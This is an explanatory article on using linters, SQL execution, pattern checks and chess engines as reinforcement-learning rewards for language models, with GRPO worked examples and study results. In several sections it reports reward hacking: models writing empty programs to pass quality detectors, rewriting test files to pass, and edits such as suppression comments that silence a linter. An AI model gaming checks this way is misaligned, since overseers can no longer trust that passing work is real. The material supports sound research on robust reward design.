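# Linters, SQL execution, chess engines and pattern checks as reward signals for language models

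## How a checking program becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number for it, and changes so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. When the system is a language model, researchers call the model the policy and the number the reward. The reward can come from an ordinary program, such as a linter that checks code for a list of faults, a database that runs a query, a regular expression that tests whether text matches a pattern, or a chess engine that scores a move. A program used this way is a checker, which many papers call a verifier.

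The older source of reward is a second neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model then trains to raise the predicted score. DeepSeek used both a reward model and checkers to train its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how much more work the reward model took. To train it for general requests, the developers assembled 66,000 pairs of answers. They used an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people to score each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box, and a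 program compares it with a stored answer. For competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, gave training on a program's pass-or-fail results its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaced the reward model in the standard setup for human feedback with a checking function, which returned 10 for an output that passed and 0 for any other. It used about 30,000 prompts with checkers, half of them maths problems with a stored answer and half requests with a testable constraint on the output. It also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

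The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. Using the checker alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to the checker's results.

### Why such rewards looked hard to game

Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Learned reward models are vulnerable to it because they make errors, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to find outputs that it overrates. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. Even for general requests, they used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

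A fixed program looked safer, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same belief elsewhere. For example, one paper described exact answer matching as unhackable, and a review argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

A confident tone or a longer explanation has no effect on a string comparison, and it is very hard to fool a compiler about whether code compiles. But each program checks only the property it tests, and code that compiles may not do what the user wanted. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", already gave evidence that these rewards can be gamed. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks usually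 fell. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cites the *Tulu 3* checks on output constraints as a case of outright reward hacking.

### One training step, worked through

Tülu 3 used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward the policy should expect. Much of the later work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the extra network and instead compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. DeepSeekMath still scored those outputs with a learned reward model, and R1 later popularized pairing GRPO with checkers.

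Take a group of eight outputs, two of which pass.

1. The policy produces eight outputs for one prompt. (R1's developers used sixteen.)
2. The checker scores each output, which gives two ones and six zeros.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 2/8 = 0.25. Each pass now stands at 0.75 and each failure at −0.25.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. A pass ends at about +1.73 and a failure at about −0.58.

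The algorithm assigns the final figure, called the output's advantage, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that output. It then adjusts the model to make tokens from passing outputs more likely and tokens from failing outputs less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities.

The scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. If the checker gave a reward of 10 for a pass, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and the change would cancel out. The advantages depend on how rare a pass is. In Mroueh's general form, a pass receives √((1−p)/p) and a failure receives −√(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of outputs that pass. With six passes out of eight, the example reverses, with +0.58 for a pass and −1.73 for a failure. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure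 on a prompt the policy has nearly mastered.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight outputs fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with k passes in a group of G, the update points from the failing outputs towards the passing ones and is scaled by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G. This factor is largest when half the outputs pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

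Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With groups of eight, about one in ten is unanimous for a prompt the policy solves a quarter of the time, and about two in three for a prompt it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured on one Llama model, and estimated that 44% of prompts would give no signal at a group size of eight and 17% at a group size of 64. These estimates are for a fixed model, and in their simulated training run the share rose as the policy mastered more prompts.

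The usual remedy, as *DAPO* (2025) proposed, is to sample more prompts than the update needs and discard those whose attempts all succeed or all fail. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to models that use search tools, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies it to database queries. ReToolSQL's training loop draws up to twelve times as many candidate prompts as it will use, generates sixteen attempts for each, and runs the resulting queries to decide which prompts to keep. Filtering avoids running the compute-heavy update step on discarded prompts, but their attempts must still be generated, and it doesn't help the policy learn from a prompt it never solves.

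### Sparse and dense, outcome and process

A sparse reward is all or nothing, while a dense reward gives partial credit, such as the share of test cases that a program passes. Partial credit can distinguish between outputs that a pass-or-fail test would score the same, so there are fewer groups in which every output gets the same score. It also gives the model ways to raise its score without doing the task.

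A reward can be graded or binary regardless of which part of the output it scores. An outcome reward scores the final answer, and a process reward scores the steps before it. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step of an output the same advantage. Training therefore makes sound steps in failed solutions less likely and reinforces mistakes in solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

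*DeepSeekMath* compared outcome rewards with process rewards. In the process version, each reasoning step received its own score, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that ended at or after it. This version beat the outcome version on two maths benchmarks. However, the step scores came from a learned model, which brings back the weakness that checkers were supposed to remove.

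Few programs can judge reasoning steps exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes one setting where such programs exist. Decisions there follow written rules that a computer can execute, so a program can check both a decision and the grounds for it. In experiments in this setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy, outcome-only rewards saturated within a few training steps, which left the policy little to learn from.

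### Where a checker goes wrong

A false positive is an output that the checker accepts even though it fails the intended goal, and a false negative is one that it rejects even though it meets the goal. Both depend on what the designers intended. For example, if a checker accepts a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning, the answer is a false positive only if the designers also wanted the reasoning to be valid.

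If one of the two passing outputs in the group of eight is a false positive, it receives +1.73, the same as the real success. A correct output among the six rejected ones receives −0.58, the same as nonsense. The formula does not distinguish these cases, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that such algorithms fully trust the reward signal.

Checkers for maths answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected about 14% of correct answers. The correct answers they rejected were typically in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the stored answer was "3 hours". The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model had written them.

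It matters whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects outputs, because the policy adapts to the checker's errors. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while exploitable errors, which are false positives the policy can learn to trigger, sometimes made the policy collapse.

Gupta and Joshi locate four places where errors enter:

- The reference answer can be wrong. The survey reports wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks.
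- The extraction of the model's answer can fail. The developers of *Tulu 3* found that searching an output for its final answer in three ways, where they had previously used one, sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points. The models had not changed at all.
- The checker itself can test too little, or test the wrong thing. One audit in the survey turned up a maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. Another found, for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests.
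- The policy can have access to the checker. A coding model with permission to edit the test files can pass by rewriting the tests. In one experiment of this kind the small model Phi-4-mini reached a hacking rate of 99.9%, and it genuinely solved 1.2% of the problems.

A checking program can give the wrong reward because it compares answers poorly, uses a wrong answer key, or can be overwritten by the policy. Each fault needs its own fix, since a more careful comparison doesn't correct the key, and a correct key doesn't stop the policy from overwriting the program that reads it.

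### What a pass establishes

The four kinds of checker differ in how much they need from their designers. A SQL executor can test for correct results only if someone has already written a correct query. A linter needs only the code and a list of faults, but passing it is weaker evidence that the code is correct, since code can have none of the listed faults and still compute the wrong thing.

| Checker | What it takes in | Needs a reference answer? | What a pass establishes |
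|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | Source code, which it does not run | No | The code shows none of the faults on the linter's list |
| SQL executor | A query and a database | Yes: a reference ("gold") query or its stored result | The query returns the same result as the gold query on that database |
| Pattern check | The text of the output | Not for form; yes if it also compares an extracted answer | The text has the required form, or the extracted answer matches |
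| Chess engine | A position and a move | No; the engine works out its own evaluation | The engine, at the search depth used, rates the move as good enough |

A chess engine reports an advantage in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) rather than a pass or fail, and a linter usually returns a list of warnings. Before either output can serve as a reward, someone has to decide how many centipawns a move may lose and still count as good, or whether an unused variable should be penalized as heavily as a security hole.

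## Linters and static analysers as rewards for better code

Unit tests check what a program does on a few chosen inputs. They don't check whether another programmer can maintain it or whether an attacker can misuse it, so a model trained only on test results isn't rewarded for writing maintainable or secure code. Programmers already use linters and static analysers to look for such faults, and several research groups have turned their output into a reward.

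### From source code to a list of warnings

A linter parses source code into a syntax tree, which records how expressions and statements nest. It then checks each part of the tree against its rules. One rule might match an unused import, and another might match a function with no description. For each match, the linter reports the rule's code, the line number and often a severity.

Besides matching patterns, analysers that look for security faults often trace data through a program from a source, where a user can supply it, to a sink, where it can do harm. Of the best-known analysers, CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, while Semgrep mostly matches structural patterns.

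Take this Python function, which looks up users by name:

```python
def find_users(cur, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cur.execute(query)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The function works for ordinary names. But if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation marks close early, the condition becomes true for every row, and the function returns every user's ID. This attack is called SQL injection. Ruff, a popular Python linter, has a rule for it, S608, which flags the second line because it builds an SQL command by joining strings.

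### Turning the warnings into a reward

The simplest way to turn a linter's output into a reward is to give 1 to code with no warnings and 0 to all other code. Code with one warning then scores the same as code with twenty. If every output in a group has at least one warning, they all score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) combines several Python analysers and gives each finding a weight, from 0.5 for an informational notice through 2.5 for a medium fault to 10 for a critical one. The quality reward is 1/(1+W), where W is the sum of the weights. Clean code scores 1, code with one medium fault scores 0.29, and code with one critical fault scores 0.09. The curve flattens quickly, so going from ten medium faults to nine raises the reward by only 0.004. But GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard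 deviation, so even that small gap can matter when the outputs in a group are about equally bad.

Pylint, an older Python linter, computes an overall score out of ten. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) divides that score by ten and keeps the Pylint version and rule set fixed so that the reward doesn't shift during training. It computes the score only for code that parses, because Pylint is unreliable on anything else.

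In other designs, the linter's effect on the reward also depends on a second check. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses findings from Bandit, a security linter for Python, to lower the reward for code that passes its tests. *BitsAI-Fix* (2025), a system that repairs lint errors, gives no reward for correctness if the repaired code does not compile.

### Three ways to silence one warning

Suppose a model must revise `find_users` so that the linter reports nothing. At least three edits achieve this.

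1. **A parameterised query.** The model replaces the joined string with `cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`. The database now treats the name purely as data, so the attack fails.
2. **A suppression comment.** The model leaves the code as it was and adds `# noqa: S608` to the flagged line. By default, Ruff then drops the warning.
3. **A constant.** The model replaces the body with `return []`. The function contains no SQL, so there is nothing to flag.

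Only the first edit is a repair. Which further check catches the other two depends on the edit:

| Version of the function | Linter, default settings | Linter with suppression switched off | Ordinary unit tests | Test with an injection string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, joined string | Flagged | Flagged | Pass | Fail |
| Parameterised query | Clean | Clean | Pass | Pass |
| Suppression comment | Clean | Flagged | Pass | Fail |
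| Returns an empty list | Clean | Clean | Fail | Pass |

Ordinary tests cannot catch the suppression comment, because it doesn't change how the function behaves. Running Ruff with `--ignore-noqa` catches it, and so does a test that enters the attack string. The empty function passes that security test because no user has the attack string as a name, so an empty list is the correct result. It fails an ordinary test that looks up an existing user.

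A reward that ignores every suppression comment would penalize correct suppressions too, because some warnings are wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which repairs analyser warnings automatically, describes a Java class with a private field that the analyser reported as unused. The rule's documentation recommended deleting the field, but that would have broken the program. The system therefore first classifies each warning as genuine or false, and suppresses those it classifies as false.

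The weights also affect which function scores higher. If a reward averages a pass-or-fail linter verdict with the share of ordinary tests passed, the parameterised query and the suppression comment both earn 1. The original function, which works but is vulnerable, earns 0.5, as does the empty function if it fails every test. Robeyns and Aitchison weight quality at 0.5, correctness at 0.3 and correct formatting at 0.2. Under their formula, the original would earn 0.64 if the injection warning counts as a medium fault, and the empty function would earn 0.70.

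### Compiler feedback in 2023

Earlier work with compilers had already made clear the risk of rewarding useless code. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) introduced RLCF, a method in which a compiler checked each Java program that the model wrote. If the compiler found an error, the training procedure cut the program off there and gave a reward of −1, so the penalty fell near the mistake and didn't extend to the code after it.

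They decided against using the compiler alone, because "many ridiculous programs compile" and a model could avoid errors by ending its program immediately. So when a program compiled, a second neural network compared it with a real solution to the same problem and predicted which was real. The model received a higher reward when its program was harder to distinguish from the real one.

RLCF made programs more likely to compile, run and produce the right output, and models trained with it often matched others two to eight times their size. But the second network needed an example solution for every problem, and it rewarded programs for resembling that solution instead of testing whether they worked.

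### REAL: a detector joined to unit tests

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also paired two signals, but used unit tests as the second. Their system, REAL, needs no example solutions.

REAL's security detector rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes data easier to trace. It marks user inputs as sources and calls such as `cur.execute` as sinks, then searches for a path from source to sink with no safeguard. It covers 18 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The team built its own detector because CodeQL performed unexpectedly poorly on their data, and tuned it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy,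 which reports missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python.

The reward is

r = α · q + (1 − α) · f

where q is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of unit tests passed. REAL averages the two signals, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Code that does not run receives −1.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO, on three datasets:

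- SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks that invite security faults of 17 kinds.
- SafeSQL has 339 training and 85 test tasks in which the program must build a database query. GPT-4.1 helped to generate them.
- APPS+ has 2,038 training and 519 test tasks from a collection of algorithmic problems, with MyPy as the quality check.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table gives the percentage of test tasks on which the code passed the unit tests, the detector, and both. It includes the ablation in which Yao and colleagues dropped one of the two signals.

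| Reward used in training | SecCodePLT+ (tests / detector / both) | SafeSQL (tests / detector / both) | APPS+ (tests / detector / both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
| Unit tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| Detector only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
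| Both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

The joint reward scored only slightly lower on each separate measure and far higher on the combined one. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on safe or maintainable solutions, which reached 46.3%, 72.9% and 46.6% on the combined measure. The one exception was the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, where fine-tuning scored 45.7% and the joint reward 39.6%.

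On SafeSQL, training with only unit tests as the reward cut the share of the model's queries that passed the detector from 88.2% to 5.9%. A query built by joining strings returns the right rows in an ordinary test, so the reward did nothing to discourage it.

Removing the unit tests from the reward hurt the smallest model most. On APPS+, its code passed the detector 99.8% of the time, but its success on the unit tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The larger models mostly kept their ability to solve the problems, even though the reward didn't require it. In early experiments on another dataset, PurpleLLaMA, a model trained on quality alone learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. This is the empty-function edit from the example above, but here the model learned it during training without being prompted.

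REAL measured code quality with the same detector that supplied the reward, which weakens its quality figures. A score of 100% on SafeSQL means that the detector found no injection fault in any of the 85 programs. The programs may still contain faults that the detector misses, and training could have reinforced those faults.

### Measuring quality by other means

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems, each with and without the quality reward. Annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen2.5 3B, without knowing which version wrote which, and preferred those from the version trained with the reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. That version also passed more unit tests (69.0% against 56.7%), but OLMo 2 1B, the smallest of the three models, passed fewer when trained with the reward (21.7% against 30.5%).

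A stricter test gave a less favourable result. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) trained two Gemma 4 models, of 31 and 26 billion parameters. The reward, modelled on REAL's, required the code to pass its tests and produce no analyser findings. Kadam then compared each trained model with its original version. Each version wrote four solutions per task, and a program kept the one with the fewest weighted findings among those that passed the public tests.

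Training reduced maintainability warnings per thousand lines from 19.2 to 12.9 for the larger model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the smaller one. The share of solutions with a security warning fell by 8 and 9 percentage points, respectively. But these counts included findings from the same analysers that guided the training.

Kadam also used four measures that did not depend on those tools: the code's complexity, a language model's rating of its quality, and two benchmarks that check whether code both works and resists attack. Applied to two models, these measures gave eight comparisons, seven of which showed no clear difference. In the eighth, the language model's quality rating favoured the trained model. Human ratings barely differed.

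Much of the apparent gain from training came from sampling several attempts. On BaxBench, a benchmark that runs attacks against working web back ends, the untrained 31-billion-parameter model produced secure and correct code 33.0% of the time with one attempt and 40.1% with four to choose from. The trained model reached 38.2% with four attempts.

The two human evaluations don't necessarily conflict. Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators chose the snippet that looked better, and the paper's example has type annotations and no unused import, both of which a linter rewards directly. Code from a 3-billion-parameter model may also have had more of these simple faults to fix than code from a much stronger model in 2026.

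### Evidence of gaming

The empty programs in REAL's early runs are the clearest documented case of a model gaming a static check. Kadam's review of 628 studies reports the same pattern more widely, with policies that learned to write trivial code and repairs that passed the analyser but did not satisfy human reviewers. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so few could have revealed subtler side effects.

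Some reward designs now include a defence against very short programs. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give 2 points for code judged secure but subtract 2 if it is less than half as long as the original model's solution. An empty program therefore gains nothing from these two terms. The length penalty would not catch a useless program of normal length. A further term rewards similarity to the original program's syntax tree.

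No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a model learning to add suppression comments from training on a linter. But a model could add them wherever the linter runs with default settings, and models have seen many such comments in human code. The comments are easy to remove before the check. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) stripped markers such as `# noqa` and `// NOSONAR` from whole repositories to compare tidy and messy code fairly.

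### How often analysers are wrong

Security researchers use "false positive" to mean a false alarm, but when an analyser supplies the reward, the term means a missed vulnerability, because the vulnerable code is rewarded as if it were safe. Calling these errors "false alarms" and "misses" avoids the confusion.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers read 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each written for a task where a particular security weakness is easy to introduce. They found that weakness in 39% of the programs.

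| Analyser | Vulnerable programs it caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both flag the program | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep about 31%. More important for training, about 32% of the programs that CodeQL passed were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all programs, so a clean result from CodeQL was only weak evidence that the code was safe.

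A smaller check gave a better result. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with human judgement on 40 generated programs and found one false alarm and two misses. People had already inspected and corrected the benchmark's queries for its particular tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

The tools did even worse on real projects. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) ran CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyser, Infer, on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ code, and measured how well the number of warnings separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every tool and version scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Newer versions of CodeQL caught more of the vulnerable code, but their false alarms rose almost in parallel. The test is harsh because a repair removes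 one fault, and the file may still contain others that deserve a warning. Even so, a reward based on these warning counts would barely have distinguished code before a security repair from code after it.

Tang and colleagues also found that about 79% of the Semgrep runs contained parsing errors or timeouts, although every run reported success. In training, code that the analyser fails to analyse could earn full reward because it produces no warnings. A safer design would treat an incomplete analysis as no result.

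False alarms tend to repeat. Sajadi (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, reviewed 500 of them, found recurring causes, and removed 81.8% by refining the queries. Because the causes recur, an unrefined analyser would penalize the same sound constructions at every step, and the policy would learn to avoid them. Misses are also systematic. The analyser never penalizes a weakness that no rule covers, so the policy can exploit the gap once it writes that weakness often enough.

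Accuracy figures for static analysers are scarce. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that only 43 papers reported the share of warnings that were correct, 39 the share of faults the tool caught, and 9 the rate of false alarms on sound code. Comparable rates for style linters do not seem to exist. A rule against unused imports is rarely wrong, but it is harder to judge whether its warning matters in a given program.

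Wu and colleagues replaced the analyser with a learned reward model because of its errors, and because CodeQL is slow and many analysers need code that compiles. On average over four test sets, the model caught 81.2% of the vulnerable code, and 59.4% of its warnings were right. Slowness is mainly a problem with the heavier tools, since Robeyns and Aitchison's collection of linters scored each output in under a second.

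### MetaLint: learning to find what linters miss

Linters can also help train models to review code. *MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a description of one bad practice, some examples and a source file, and asked it to list the offending lines. The linter Ruff supplied the correct answers for Python. The aim was to teach the model to apply any written description, including those of practices that no linter can check.

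Python's `random.choice`, for example, is fine in a game but unsafe for choosing the characters of a password, where programmers should use `secrets.choice`. The code looks the same in both cases, so a rule has to detect what the result is used for.

The model was first trained to imitate Ruff's answers on about 53,000 examples covering 50 practices. It then wrote five answers to each prompt, and a program scored each answer by how well its line numbers overlapped with Ruff's. Pairs of answers with clearly different scores became training data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely.

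For the final test, the researchers took 15 harder practices from Python's official design documents and labelled 536 examples by hand. Qwen3-4B's detection F-score, which balances the share of correct warnings against the share of violations found, rose from 25.9% to 70.4%. Imitation alone had lowered it to 13.8%, so the gain came from the second stage.

The F-score somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because about 52% of the examples contained a violation and a program that flagged every file would score roughly 68%. The share of warnings that were correct is more informative, and it rose from 52.7%, about what random flagging would give, to 70.3%. The share of violations found rose from 17.2% to 70.4%. The trained model had therefore learned something about practices that Ruff's rules don't cover.

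It was much worse at pointing to the right lines. The best localisation score, 26.7%, came from a version that reasons step by step before answering and scored 64.7% for detection. The version that scored 70.4% for detection reached 25.0% for localisation, but 66.1% on practices that Ruff can check, including many not seen in training.

Training on a linter's labels can carry over to practices that the linter cannot check, but the effect is much weaker for locating a fault than for detecting that one exists, so a reviewer who receives the warning still has to search the file. Naik and colleagues chose the harder practices because rule-based matching could not detect them reliably, so Ruff could not have supplied the reward for training on them directly.

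## Running SQL queries to reward correct answers

Unlike a linter, a program that runs a database query can compare the result with a known correct answer. Researchers use this comparison as a reward in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query.

The model reads the question together with the database's schema, which lists the tables and their columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, give the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The model has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a condition:

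```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

Most experiments use BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases, with a gold query for each question. The training set has 9,428 questions, and the development set, on which researchers usually report scores, has 1,534. Spider, an older and easier benchmark, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases.

### Comparing two results

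Comparing the text of two queries would reject many correct ones. The conditions `dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1` and `active = 1 AND dept = 'Sales'` select the same rows but are different strings. Execution match compares results instead:

1. The checker runs the gold query and stores the result, often once before training starts.
2. It runs the model's query on the same database.
3. If the database reports an error, such as a misspelt column, or the query exceeds a time limit, there is no result to compare and the query fails.
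4. Otherwise the query passes if the two results match.

BIRD's official test counts two query results as a match if they contain the same set of rows. Row order and repeated rows make no difference, but column order does, because the values within each row stay in order.

Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025) object in *Think2SQL* that this test passes a query that lists the same customer five times and fails one that returns the right columns in a different order. Their comparison requires the same number of rows, sorts the values within each row, and then sorts the rows.

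| Difference from the gold result | BIRD's official test | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in a different order | Match | Match |
| Some rows repeated | Match | No match |
| Columns in a different order | No match | Match |
| An extra column | No match | No match |

The choice of test can move a score by several points. One of the models in *Think2SQL* scored 62.7% on BIRD's development set under the official test and 57.0% under the stricter one. The stricter test sorts the values within each row, so it still passes a query that swaps the winner and loser of every game. Neither test checks row order, so a query that should return a ranking earns full credit with the rows in any order.

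### An execution reward from 2017

Seq2SQL used execution results as a reward in 2017, before large language models became the standard approach to the task. Its benchmark was WikiSQL, which has 80,654 questions, each about a single Wikipedia table. The model learned by imitation which column to select and whether to count or sum it. Reinforcement learning trained only the `WHERE` clause, whose conditions can come in any order.

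*CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) reports Seq2SQL's reward as +1 for a correct result, −1 for a valid query with a wrong result, and −2 for an invalid query. Because GRPO normalises rewards, these values would be equivalent to 1, 1/3 and 0. A valid query with a wrong result would then receive a third of the full reward, more than in some recent designs.

### What a near miss should earn

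Researchers still disagree about how much reward a wrong query should get. Partial credit helps when every attempt at a question fails, but only if it gives more to queries that are closer to correct.

Suppose a company has three departments. A spent 3 million, B spent exactly 1.5 million, and C spent 0.4 million. The question is which departments spent at least 1.5 million, and the gold query returns A and B:

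```sql
SELECT name FROM departments WHERE spend >= 1500000
```

If the model's query omits the condition, it returns A, B and C, and the all-or-nothing reward is 0. Two of the three returned rows are correct, so precision is 2/3. The query returns both of the correct rows, so recall is 1. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

That is a high score for a query that ignores the only condition in the question. Another model writes `>` instead of `>=`, so its query returns only A. This query is one character away from correct, but its F1 score is 0.67.

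Partial credit can also depend on how closely the query's text resembles the gold query's. One measure compares the tables and columns that the two queries use, and another compares their bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words and symbols. Each divides the number of items that both queries contain by the number that at least one contains.

| Condition in the model's query | Result | All-or-nothing | F1 | Shared tables and columns | Shared bigrams |
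|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NOT spend < 1500000` (correct) | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| None | A, B, C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| `spend > 1500000` | A | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 |

The text measures rank the two wrong queries more sensibly than F1 does. But the bigram measure gives its lowest score to the correct query, whose condition is worded differently from the gold query's.

Omitting the condition earns a high reward here because the correct answer includes most of the table. If only two of 1,000 departments qualified, the F1 score would be about 0.004. But even a small difference in reward can have a large effect under GRPO. If two of eight attempts omit the condition and the other six use `>`, the two get an advantage of +1.73 and the six get −0.58, just as if the two had been correct.

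### Arctic-Text2SQL-R1: almost all or nothing

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue for a very simple reward. Their models, from the data company Snowflake, receive:

- 1 if the query's result matches the gold result
- 0.1 if the query runs but returns something else
- 0 if it does not run

They describe this as a reward for execution correctness alone, but the 0.1 rewards valid syntax, and it can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose that none of eight attempts is correct, six run and two crash. GRPO normalises the rewards to +0.58 for each wrong query that runs and −1.73 for each crash. If one of the six is correct, it gets +2.62, the other five get −0.28 each and the crashes get −0.60 each. So the bonus pushes the policy towards wrong but valid queries only when no attempt is correct.

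Before training, the developers removed about 1,400 questions from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider because their gold queries took more than five seconds or returned nothing. When the gold result is empty, any query that returns nothing matches it, even if the query is wrong. The developers then added 11,811 synthetic questions and sampled 16 attempts per question.

The final models start from OmniSQL, a family of Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned on many synthetic SQL examples. Accuracy on BIRD's development set rose from 63.9% to 68.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 64.2% to 70.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 64.5% to 70.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The largest model scored 71.8% on the test set, the best single-model result at its release in May 2025. According to Dave and colleagues, the data company Databricks later reached 73.6% with a 32-billion-parameter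 model that also learned from execution results.

These scores show that a simple reward is enough for strong results, but not that it is better than a more detailed one. Yao and colleagues report that more finely graded rewards made their models "lazy", meaning that they settled for easy short-term gains, but give no figures for those runs. They do report that, with the reward unchanged, accuracy rose from 64.9% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 66.6% with fresh attempts generated throughout training, 67.9% with OmniSQL as the starting model, and 70.5% with a better prompt.

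### Reasoning-SQL: six rewards added together

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, take the opposite view. They argue that an all-or-nothing reward treats a nearly correct query like a hopeless one, and they add up six terms:

r = 3 · execution + 2 · judge + syntax + schema + bigrams + format

The schema and bigram terms are the text measures from the departments example. The syntax term rewards any query that runs without an error, and the format term checks that the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags. The judge is a language model that compares a failed query with the gold query and scores how similar they are.

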